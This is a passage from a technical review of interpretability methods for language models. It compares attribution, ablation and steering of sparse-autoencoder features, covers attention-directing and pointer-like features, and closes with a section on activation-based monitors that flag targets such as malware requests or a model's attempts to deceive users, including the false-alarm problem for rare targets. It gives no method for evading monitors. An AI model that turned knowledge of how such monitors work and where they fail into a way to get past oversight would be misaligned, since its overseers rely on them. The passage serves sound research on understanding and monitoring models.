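
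$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_k}$$

They used ten points, which takes more compute but no longer assumes a constant slope.

The features with the largest estimated effects form the nodes of a circuit, and a similar calculation gives the strength of the connections between them. To test a circuit, the team set everything outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's performance remained. When the task was to choose the right verb form, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison is biased towards the features, because some of their nodes represent the SAE's reconstruction error, and each of those counts as one node even though it is a whole vector.

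One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and other features detect the start of the clause that separates the subject from its verb. Attention carries the subject's number to the last token, where late features promote the matching verb forms. The number detectors are input features, but the model needs them to write the correct verb. This description comes from an 86-node version of the circuit that preserved only 21% of the model's performance, so it is a partial account of the computation.

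The result of an ablation also depends on the choice of $m$. In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to recognise a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so the classifier partly learned gender instead. One of the features it relied on detects words about women and also promotes words such as "husband" and "née". When the team ablated the features that a person had judged irrelevant to the task, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on balanced data, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This shows that the features affected the classifier, but it doesn't show how they affect the model's next-word prediction.

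### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use attribution to map how the features active on one prompt affect one another. They replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that fixing these values makes the model linear around the prompt, so the contributions to any feature add together.

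Let $P$ be the matrix that carries a vector from the point where feature $s$ writes to the point where a later feature $t$ reads. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,(e_t\cdot P\,d_s)$$

If $t$ is an output token, its unembedding vector takes the place of the encoder direction $e_t$. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens and for the transcoders' errors. The documentation of the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* specifies that each edge is a direct effect, so influence that passes through a third feature appears on that feature's edges.

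For example, suppose the source $s$ is a Texas feature with an activation of 3, the target $t$ is a "say Austin" feature, and $e_t\cdot P\,d_s$ is 0.4. The edge between them is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.6 and an error node 0.2, the edges into "say Austin" add up to 2. Apart from a constant, this sum determines the feature's activation. Edges into a feature show what it responds to on this prompt, and edges out of it show what it affects, so one graph contains evidence about both roles.

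Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not show effects a feature has by changing where an attention head attends. The graph also describes the transcoders, which only approximate the original MLP blocks. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, points out that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model. Ablations in the replacement model cannot reveal such errors, because the graph came from that model. *DifFRACT* therefore ablates each source in the unmodified generator and compares the changes in other features with the graph's predictions.

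### Two ways to miss a cause

Attribution fails when an effect has levelled off. Suppose the output is $y = \min(a, 3)$ and $a = 5$, so that $y = 3$. A slightly larger or smaller $a$ leaves $y$ unchanged, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution is $5\times 0 = 0$. But ablating $a$ lowers $y$ from 3 to 0. Integrated gradients gives the correct value because it uses the average slope between 0 and 5. The slope is 1 up to $a = 3$ and 0 after that, so the average is 0.6 and the attribution is $5\times 0.6 = 3$.

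Probabilities level off in a similar way. If one of two candidate tokens leads by 8 logits, its probability is 99.97%. If a single feature supplies the whole lead, ablating it would cut the probability to 50%, but attribution predicts a fall of only 0.3 percentage points. Using the difference between the two logits as $m$ avoids this problem.

Ablation can miss an input's effect when another input acts as a backup. Suppose $y = \max(a, b)$ and $a = b = 4$. Ablating either input alone leaves $y$ at 4 because the other is still 4, but ablating both lowers $y$ by 4. A researcher who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

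Attribution can do better in this case, though not reliably. At an exact tie, the slope is undefined. If $a$ is 4.1 instead, the slope for $a$ is 1, so attribution assigns 4.1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, while ablating $a$ lowers $y$ by just 0.1. Integrated gradients along $a$ also gives 0.1, because the slope is zero until $a$ passes 4. A method that approximates ablation better also misses what ablation misses. Steering easily shows that both inputs can affect $y$, because setting either one to 4 when both are at zero raises $y$ to 4.

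Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this failure to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, neither throw counts as a cause under this theory. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, the second cause acts only if the first is missing. Researchers have found preemption in language models, where "backup" attention heads take over when others are ablated.

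Mueller recommends both ablating a component where it is active and steering it where it is inactive, by injecting a high activation. Mueller also concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference. Preemption is therefore a better-supported concern than overdetermination.

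The same paper's second argument is that an event can cause a second event, which causes a third, without the first causing the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, a strong edge from feature A to feature B and another from B to the output do not show that ablating A would change the output. Reading an attribution graph from end to end can therefore give a false account of what an early feature does.

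Ignoring such features can also leave a circuit incomplete, because an early detector can look unimportant when measured by its effect on the final output and still be essential to a later feature. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists, but their circuit did not show how it arises. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the next word. The new circuit contained features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Several of these features had been absent from the original circuit.

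### Active features and influential features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested whether the most active features also matter most to the answer. They used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly, each based on a passage of about 120 words. For each question, they ranked an SAE's features in two ways, by average activation and by average activation times gradient. They then set the top features to zero at every token and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

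The table shows the percentage of answers that remained exactly right. "Half" means half the number of features active at the last token, which is about 51 in layer 9 of Gemma and 26 in Llama.

| Model and layer | Features removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | Half | 53.4 | 30.6 |
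| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Half | 73.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Half | 69.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 25 | 10 | 80.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 25 | Half | 65.7 | 48.6 |

Removing the lowest-ranked features under either method left at least 96% of answers right. Removing features by the gradient ranking did more damage, as expected, since that ranking estimates the damage. The size of the gap and the small overlap between the two rankings are more informative. In layer 9, only 18% of the features in the top half by activation were also in the top half by attribution.

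Shu and colleagues also compared the top features across different questions about the same passage. From one question to the next, 90% of the top features by activation stayed the same, but only 50% of the top features by attribution did. The passage largely determines which features are active, but which of them the model uses depends on the question.

The influential features were much less useful for steering. The team replaced the top features for one question with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. It did so 8.0% of the time with ten features chosen by attribution, and 4.6% of the time with ten chosen by activation. Inserting more features worked less well because the text lost coherence. Removing the same number of features had spoiled almost half of the answers, so a set of features can be necessary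 for an answer without being enough to produce it.

### How closely attribution matches intervention

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports the most direct test of attribution on SAE features. It covers GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including capital cities and simple arithmetic. For small steering steps, attribution was almost exact, with a median ratio of measured to predicted effect between 1.000 and 1.001. When ablating a single feature had an effect, attribution predicted its direction in 91 to 97% of cases.

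They compared this with a prediction from activations alone, made by regressing the model's output on each feature's activation. The regression predicted the direction of change correctly only 17 to 35% of the time, counting a prediction of no change as wrong, partly because it used only activations at the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had an effect that the regression missed completely, nearly always because they never fired on that token.

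The other, more fundamental reason is that ordinary text can't always show which activations affect the output. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first will predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but steering the first number alone won't change the output. More text can't reveal this difference, because the two numbers are equal in all of it. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which covers correlations, differences between class averages and probe weights.

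In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the first edit was four times as large. The lower-ranked feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Attribution closely predicted both results. The team chose this example after seeing the overall results.

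Attribution is less accurate about the size of larger effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with exact activation patching, mainly for attention heads, in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one case, GPT-2 had to name the person who receives a book. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping together and John is the one giving the book, the sentence should end with "Mary". Attribution ranked a head that detects repeated words 27th instead of 7th because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

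They found that most of the error comes from curvature in the later layers, meaning that the slope itself changes as the patched activation moves. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) \approx \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. On the book task in GPT-2, this reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3%. On recalling facts in Gemma 2 2B, even five steps only brought the error down from 52% to 41%. The single-step correction would also fail on $\min(a,3)$, because at $a = 5$ the curve is flat and has no curvature either.

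The two studies are compatible. Guo and colleagues used small steps for steering and checked the direction of ablation effects, whereas Zhang and Wang replaced the output of whole attention heads and checked the size of the effects. Attribution is therefore better evidence of the direction of a feature's effect than of its size.

It is also practical to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt tended to have the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur across prompts. For average effects on a fact-recall task, corrections learned from a few earlier prompts cut the error by 75 to 79%.

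Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, reached a more negative result. They applied three attribution methods to SAE features in GPT-2 small to find which mattered for the sentiment of film reviews. The methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlation with the size of measured steering effects was at most 0.28, and they did not predict the direction of those effects at all. The attributions, however, explained the output of a probe, a separate classifier trained on the features, while the steering effects concerned the model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The result therefore shows that attribution to a probe does not carry over to the model, and that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention. It is not evidence against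 attribution to the model's own logits.

### Unusual activations, SAE error and single prompts

Steering often pushes a feature far beyond the activations it normally reaches. Guo and colleagues found that attribution still predicted the direction of nearly all effects when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Attribution may therefore predict Arad and colleagues' output score poorly, because that score depends on a very large push.

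Steering in the wrong direction can also make a working feature look inert. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a simple model in which a learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature. Steering along that direction pushed the output into the negative range, which the model cuts off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

Ablation can create unusual activations too. Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, which is off most of the time, but not for many neurons. Researchers often set neurons to their average instead, but the average may be a value that never occurs. Mueller cites the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, where no activations occur.

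Some experiments replace the model's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, so the measured change includes the SAE's error as well as the feature's effect. Suppose a logit is 10 in the original model, 8 with the full reconstruction and 7.5 with the feature removed as well. Only 0.5 of the total drop of 2.5 is the feature's effect. Researchers can isolate that effect either by using the full reconstruction as the baseline, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did, or by subtracting only $a_i d_i$ from the original vector and leaving the error in place, as Guo and colleagues did.

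The error may also contain information that the model needs. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, it made up 1 to 15% of the variance, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes two checks. The first gives the model only the reconstruction, to see if it is enough for the task. The second replaces the reconstruction with an average and keeps the error, to see if the model can still do the task. If it can, ablating individual features will understate how much the model relies on the concept.

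Finally, a result may hold for only one prompt, because a gradient or an attribution graph describes a single text. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the replacement model behind a graph matches the original model only on the given input, because its error terms are specific to that input. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) addresses this by building a new graph for each small change to a prompt and measuring how much each feature's activation varies across the graphs.

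Averaging over prompts can cancel out effects that change direction from one prompt to another, as it can in the Jacobian lens. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that, among active features, attributions for individual sentences had a weak positive correlation with the direction of ablation effects, while attributions averaged over many sentences had a negative correlation.

### Which test supports which claim

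| Claim about a feature | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It detects a pattern | Its activations on text with the pattern and on similar text without it | Any effect on the output |
| The model needed it for this output | Ablation, with the SAE error left in place | High activation, or success in steering |
| It contributed, but has a backup | Ablation of the feature and its likely backups together | Ablation of the feature alone |
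| It can make the model write about a concept | Steering at several strengths, with a check that the text stays coherent | Ablation or attribution |
| It passes information from one feature to another | Edges in an attribution graph, confirmed by ablation in the original model | The graph alone |

Attribution does not settle any of these claims, but it can narrow thousands of features down to the few worth ablating.

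Labelling a feature as an input feature requires evidence from its activations, and a large ablation effect does not count against the label. Ablating the number detectors in Pythia-70M has a large effect because the model uses what they detect. Steering is the essential test for an output feature, because the role is defined by a change that a person can recognise in the text. But steering shows only what a feature can do. A feature may steer well but have almost no measurable effect on the texts where it is naturally active. Such a feature lets researchers control the model but does not explain what the model normally does.

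## Features that fit neither kind

A model may need a feature that neither recognises nor promotes a particular word, such as one that changes which earlier words the model uses for its answer. Such features might explain why Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in some middle layers of Gemma 2, since both scores depend on a list of tokens. Researchers have since found features that change what the model attends to, features that take part in operations such as copying, and representations that many parts of the network both write and read.

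### Features that direct attention

An attention block contains several heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices to compute a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then gathers information from each position in proportion to its share.

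A feature can influence the output just by changing how an attention head divides its attention. Suppose a head can attend to two names, "Mary" with a score of 2 and "John" with a score of 0. It gives "Mary" 88% of its attention and "John" 12%. If one feature at the current position causes the whole difference in scores, ablating it makes the shares equal, and the model may become less likely to write "Mary". But the feature has no fixed connection with that name, and in another sentence it might favour "John".

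Liu and Deng look for such features by multiplying each feature's decoder direction by the query and key matrices of every head $h$ in the next layer:

$$q_i^{(h)} = \text{norm}(d_i)\,W_Q^{(h)}, \qquad k_i^{(h)} = \text{norm}(d_i)\,W_K^{(h)}$$

The first vector shows how an active feature changes the query at its own position. The second shows how it changes the key there, and so how much attention that position receives from later ones. Both start from the decoder direction, because a head reads what the feature contributes to the stream. For feature $i$ on the query side and feature $j$ on the key side, the score is

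$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)}\cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. On real text, the attention score between two positions is roughly the sum of $a_i a_j s_{ij}^{(h)}$ over all pairs of active features, one from each position. The weights determine how a pair interacts, and the text determines which pairs occur.

To find features with a specialised effect, Liu and Deng simulated attention over the whole SAE, as if each feature were a separate position in a text. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten keys. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries. About 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B are query specialists and 3% are key hubs. The figures are 54% and 6% for Gemma 2 9B, but 10% and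 1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These percentages depend heavily on the simulation. In a real text, perhaps a few hundred features are active at once, but in the simulation each feature competes with every other feature in the SAE. Llama's SAEs have twice as many features as Gemma 2 9B's, which makes it harder for any one feature to dominate. A larger SAE may also split a concept among several features. If two features each carry half of a direction, each gets half the score and may fall below the cutoff.

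The specialists do affect attention on real text. Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 of them per layer on the text that activated each one most. They matched each one with a control feature as in their logit experiment, but chose controls that were not specialists in any head. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention shares 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its control (medians by layer). For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37.

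Again, the control only had to be active, while the specialist was at its strongest. Removing a key hub also had a small absolute effect, typically changing the attention it received from later positions by about a tenth of a percentage point, averaged over 50 to 80 positions. The experiment stopped at the next layer's attention, so it doesn't show whether the model's output changed.

These features may be concentrated in the middle of the model, but this is less clear. In both sizes of Gemma 2, the average score before softmax is negative in the first and last layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama it is negative almost everywhere, but its magnitude also peaks in the middle. Liu and Deng infer that features take part in attention most there.

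Liu and Deng average each query's scores over all the keys, but softmax ignores that average. A query with scores of 12 and 10 produces the same attention shares as one with scores of 2 and 0. They use this to explain why Llama's negative scores are harmless, but it applies equally to Gemma's positive ones. Their specialists are better evidence because they are defined after softmax. These specialists occur at every depth. In Gemma 2, their number rises and falls every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between attending to nearby text and attending to the full text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, doesn't show the pattern.

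Liu and Deng also compared the attention scores of features with coherent token lists to those of other features. In most layers of Gemma 2 and in the later layers of Llama, features with coherent output lists had lower scores on average, though the two groups overlapped considerably. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise tokens could have higher scores than the rest. These comparisons also use pre-softmax scores, so they share some of the weakness of the averages.

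If the early result holds, the features that direct attention are not a separate group. A feature that recognises "primary" could also make later positions attend to that word, and this may be one of the main ways an early input feature affects the output.

### Features whose effect depends on the prompt

In programming, a variable can hold a value, such as a number, or a pointer, which gives the location of a value stored elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) borrows these terms for features. A value-like feature, such as one for Paris, is tied to the same information wherever it is active. A pointer-like feature supports the same operation in different prompts, but the prompt supplies the content. For example, it might help the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

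They studied SAEs at layer 12 of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using five tasks:

- In Literal Sequence Copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to write the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words. For instance, "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The model has to spot the set among other words and write its label.
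- PrOntoQA uses invented categories. After examples in which every "storpist" is a "stopin", the model has to complete the same rule for a new individual.
- Token Translation asks for the translation of a single word after a few examples, such as "Apfel" for "apple".
- RAVEL asks which country a city is in. It also tests whether an intervention can change the country without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

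The copying, Word Content and PrOntoQA tasks are meant to involve pointer-like features, and RAVEL is meant to involve value-like ones. Translation is a mixture of the two, because the prompt sets the operation but the answer comes from the model's knowledge of vocabulary.

For RAVEL, the team used an optimisation procedure to search for a small set of features that could be swapped between cities to change the country. It selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the SAE. For each of the other tasks, the team instead kept features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples and were similarly reliable across prompt templates and mappings. This left between 4 and 78 features per task and SAE.

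Some of the reliably active features recur across tasks. In one SAE, four of the five copying features are also among the nine Word Content features. None of them appears in that SAE's RAVEL set.

To test whether the model's answers depended on these features, the team ablated all the features in each set at once at the last position of the prompt, leaving the SAE's error in place. The table gives the percentage of answers that remained correct, followed by the average for 20 random sets of the same size with similar activity. The starting accuracy was 100% because the team used only examples the model had answered correctly. ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs keep their features sparse in different ways, and each SAE here has about 65,000 features.

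| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Word Content | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Token Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

In the most extreme case, removing 20 features cut accuracy on PrOntoQA to 17.9%, while removing a random set of 20 left it at 92.1% on average. The random sets can't be a perfect match, since most of the features active in nearly every example had already been selected.

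The result also doesn't show what the selected features do. A feature that is active just before every answer might help to copy the right word, or it might only detect that an answer is due. Removing either kind could lower accuracy, so it would help to know whether the model then writes the wrong word from the prompt or stops giving an answer of the right form.

### The shapes of the effects

To see whether each feature has a consistent effect, Hoang and colleagues ablated it in up to 64 contexts where it was active. For each context $c$, they recorded the change in the logits:

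$$\Delta_i^{(c)} = y^{(c)}(\hat{x}_{-i}) - y^{(c)}(\hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{-i}$ is the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ without feature $i$, and $y^{(c)}$ runs the rest of the model on that prompt. Each change is a vector with one number per vocabulary token. To test for a single shared direction, they took the average cosine over all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of the feature's $n$ contexts:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\cos\big(\Delta_i^{(c)},\Delta_i^{(c')}\big)$$

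A value near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the logits in the same direction every time. A low value can have several causes. If two effects point one way and two point exactly the opposite way, the average is $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, even though all four lie on one line. The team therefore also tested whether the effects lay on a line, formed a few clusters or stayed within a small number of dimensions. They called the effects diffuse if the changes appeared high-dimensional or scattered, and gave no label if the effects met none of their criteria.

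The first column below combines the feature sets from all three SAEs for the four tasks other than RAVEL. It counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. The other columns cover the RAVEL features that were active in at least eight contexts.

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like candidates | RAVEL, ReLU | RAVEL, TopK | RAVEL, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
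| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Line with two ends, or clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No label | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Of the 80 pointer-like candidates with a label, 74 had diffuse effects. Effects stayed within a few dimensions for 14 to 36% of value-like features, compared with about 1% of pointer-like candidates. But value-like features were no more likely to have a single direction. Only 25 of 10,632 did, compared with 3 of 239 pointer-like candidates. Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating a feature for France might raise the logit for "Japan" in one prompt and for a language such as "Spanish" in another.

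A feature can behave consistently and still give a diffuse result. Suppose a feature raises the logit of the correct answer by 2 in every prompt. If 50 prompts have 50 different answers, the effects are all perpendicular and the average cosine is 0, even though the feature always has the same effect on the correct answer. The selection also makes such variation likely, because it favours features that are active across many different answers, whereas a feature for Japan would be active mainly when the answer is "Japan".

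A feature with hardly any effect could also look diffuse, because the analysis includes any change larger than numerical zero and ignores its size. Tiny, essentially random changes therefore count as much as large ones. The accuracy results don't rule this out because they come from removing whole sets of features. Checking whether removing each feature lowers the logit of the correct answer would help separate real pointers from weak features.

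The study covers one layer of one model and uses short, artificial prompts. Two-thirds of the pointer-like candidates received no label. The study shows that a small set of features can be essential to an answer without each feature promoting its own fixed list of tokens. The evidence that the individual features act as pointers is weaker. If they do, Arad and colleagues' output score would miss them, because its prompt, "In my experience," contains nothing for the model to copy.

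### Representations that many circuits share

A model would also benefit from storing some results in a form that many later computations can use. Global workspace theory in neuroscience similarly proposes that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store that many specialised processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for such a store using the token vectors of the Jacobian lens, one per vocabulary token at each layer. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth given as a percentage.

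Up to a depth of about 38%, the lens gives mostly noise. From there to about 92%, it shows concepts that often persist from one token to the next and usually are not the next word. In the last few layers, its top token changes with each position and increasingly matches the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call these "motor" layers, by analogy with the parts of the brain that control movement.

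The early noise could come from a failure of the lens, since Liu and Deng found many early features in Llama that match input tokens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do not rule this out, but they also found a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the mixture. From a depth of about 38%, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

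The middle layers contain concepts that are neither in the text nor about to appear in it. In one test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then the rest of the word in the final layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only near the output.

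These concepts also affect the model's answers in ways that depend on the question. Replacing the token vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent made the model give China's capital, language and continent. The vector's effect depends on which later computation uses it, so it doesn't promote one set of words.

The same test on other countries, months, animals and number words succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It often failed when the original concept was weak in the lens's reading. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none for number words. The model might represent small numbers in some other way, or the token vectors might not match the directions it uses for them.

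A model does not always use its vector for a concept in tasks that involve the concept. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A vector can therefore be essential for one task and irrelevant to another, so ablating it on a single task is not enough to determine its role.

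### How widely the shared vectors connect

The weights provide separate evidence that many components use these representations. In the middle layers, the next MLP block responds up to about ten times as strongly to token vectors as to random directions of the same length. It responds to the output vectors of individual neurons about as strongly as to random directions.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also divided SAE features into six groups according to how strongly the lens linked each one to a few specific tokens. They sampled equally from the groups and found which decoder direction best matched each neuron's input weights. If the groups were equally connected, each would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. At the peak, the group with the strongest token links had 42% and the weakest had 6%. The groups ranked in the same order for the neurons' output weights. Connections to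 neurons that read these directions peaked early in the middle band, and connections to neurons that write them peaked late.

Some of this follows from how the lens works. It finds directions that have a large average effect on the final layer, so later layers should respond to them more than to random directions. But that does not explain why neurons also write along these directions so often.

Attention heads carry the same representations between positions. The team switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that passed on token vectors most strongly and accurately. At the most affected depths, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the team switched off random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Switching off the selected heads therefore affected what the model represented internally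 much more than what it was about to write.

Token vectors connect more strongly to the weights that determine what attention moves than to the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. This suggests that the shared concepts and Liu and Deng's attention specialists are at least partly different groups, but the two studies used different models and did not compare the same features.

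The SAE features from this study can be sorted in a way that resembles the division into input and output features. Some are strongly linked to a few tokens and are usually most active just before the model writes one of them. These motor features closely resemble output features. Others have equally strong links but respond to a concept when the model is not about to name it. One has "limit" and its translations as its top tokens but fires on phrases such as "strictly positive". This second group makes up at most about 15% of the features in any layer.

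Most features have no strong link to particular tokens, such as those for the headings in academic papers or for the first digit of a page range in a citation. These features clearly detect something in the text, so they may be input features that Arad and colleagues' input score misses. A feature that scores low on both measures therefore does not necessarily have some other role.

### Three answers

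One argument that these features refute the division is that there are so many of them. Only about a quarter of Gemma 2's features have coherent output lists, and 40 to 54% direct attention in a specialised way in at least one head. The pointer-like sets also show that features outside the two groups can be essential to an answer. Even the clearest input features may not fit, because some of Llama's early token detectors also seem to direct attention. If detecting a word and changing what later layers do with it are parts of one job, the label "input feature" describes only the detection.

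Features that fit neither kind mainly count against the claim that every feature belongs to one of the two groups. The terms can still describe the features that do fit. Some apparent exceptions come from the tests, which rely on single tokens and, for the output score, on one neutral prompt.

Another answer is that the division into input and output features applies only to the first and last layers. Evidence from different models and methods supports this. In Llama, features that match input tokens have almost disappeared by layer 11 of 32, about a third of the way through. The change comes at a similar depth in Claude. Lad and colleagues' stages of inference also include one that builds features, between reading words and predicting them.

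The later boundary is less clear. Claude's motor layers make up only about the last 8% of the model, but Arad and colleagues found output features throughout the last third of Gemma 2. Their "activism" feature, for example, is at 69% of the model's depth, which in Claude is well inside the band of shared concepts. A feature there might be an output feature because later layers can use its concept in many ways. Attention specialists are also a problem for this answer because they appear in the first and last layers too.

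The remaining option is to add a third role, the intermediate feature, which would mainly provide information that later components use differently in different contexts. The best example is the "France" vector. Replacing it changes the answers to several questions in the right way, which is positive evidence for the role rather than just a low score on two other tests. This makes a third role the most convincing answer for shared concepts, although the evidence comes mostly from token vectors, not individual SAE features.

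The features that the two-way division leaves out don't seem to form a single category. Shared concepts provide content, whereas attention specialists affect which content the model retrieves. Pointer-like features might do either. Applying Liu and Deng's query and key projections to the 20 PrOntoQA features whose removal cut accuracy to 17.9% could help show which. If those features strongly affect which earlier words later heads attend to, they help select the answer. Otherwise, they may carry information about the answer itself, or simply signal that the model should give one.

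## Whether monitoring should rely on input features

A monitor is a program that watches a language model at work and raises an alarm when it finds a particular target, such as a request for malware or an attempt to deceive the user. Some monitors read only the text, and others also read the model's activations. The argument for building the second kind on input features has three premises:

1. A monitor needs a signal that tracks its target, meaning that the signal is strong when the target is present and weak when it is absent.
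2. The signal does not have to come from a feature that causes the model's behaviour. A smoke alarm works because smoke accompanies fire, even though smoke doesn't cause fire.
3. Input features track their targets better than other features do, because detecting a pattern is their main role.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is mostly right. The third holds for targets in the text, such as a request for malware. It is doubtful for targets in the model itself, such as an intention to deceive. Reading activations could add the most to reading the text for targets of this second kind.

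### Rare targets

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a signal tracks a target. It is the probability that a random example with the target scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC may not be enough if the target is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in 10,000 contain the target, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. Models presumably try to deceive their users in far fewer than 1% of conversations, so false alarms would be a serious problem even for a very good detector.

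### Detection and steering in AxBench

If the same directions were best for both detection and control, there would be little reason to choose features separately for monitoring. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by evaluating the same methods on both tasks.

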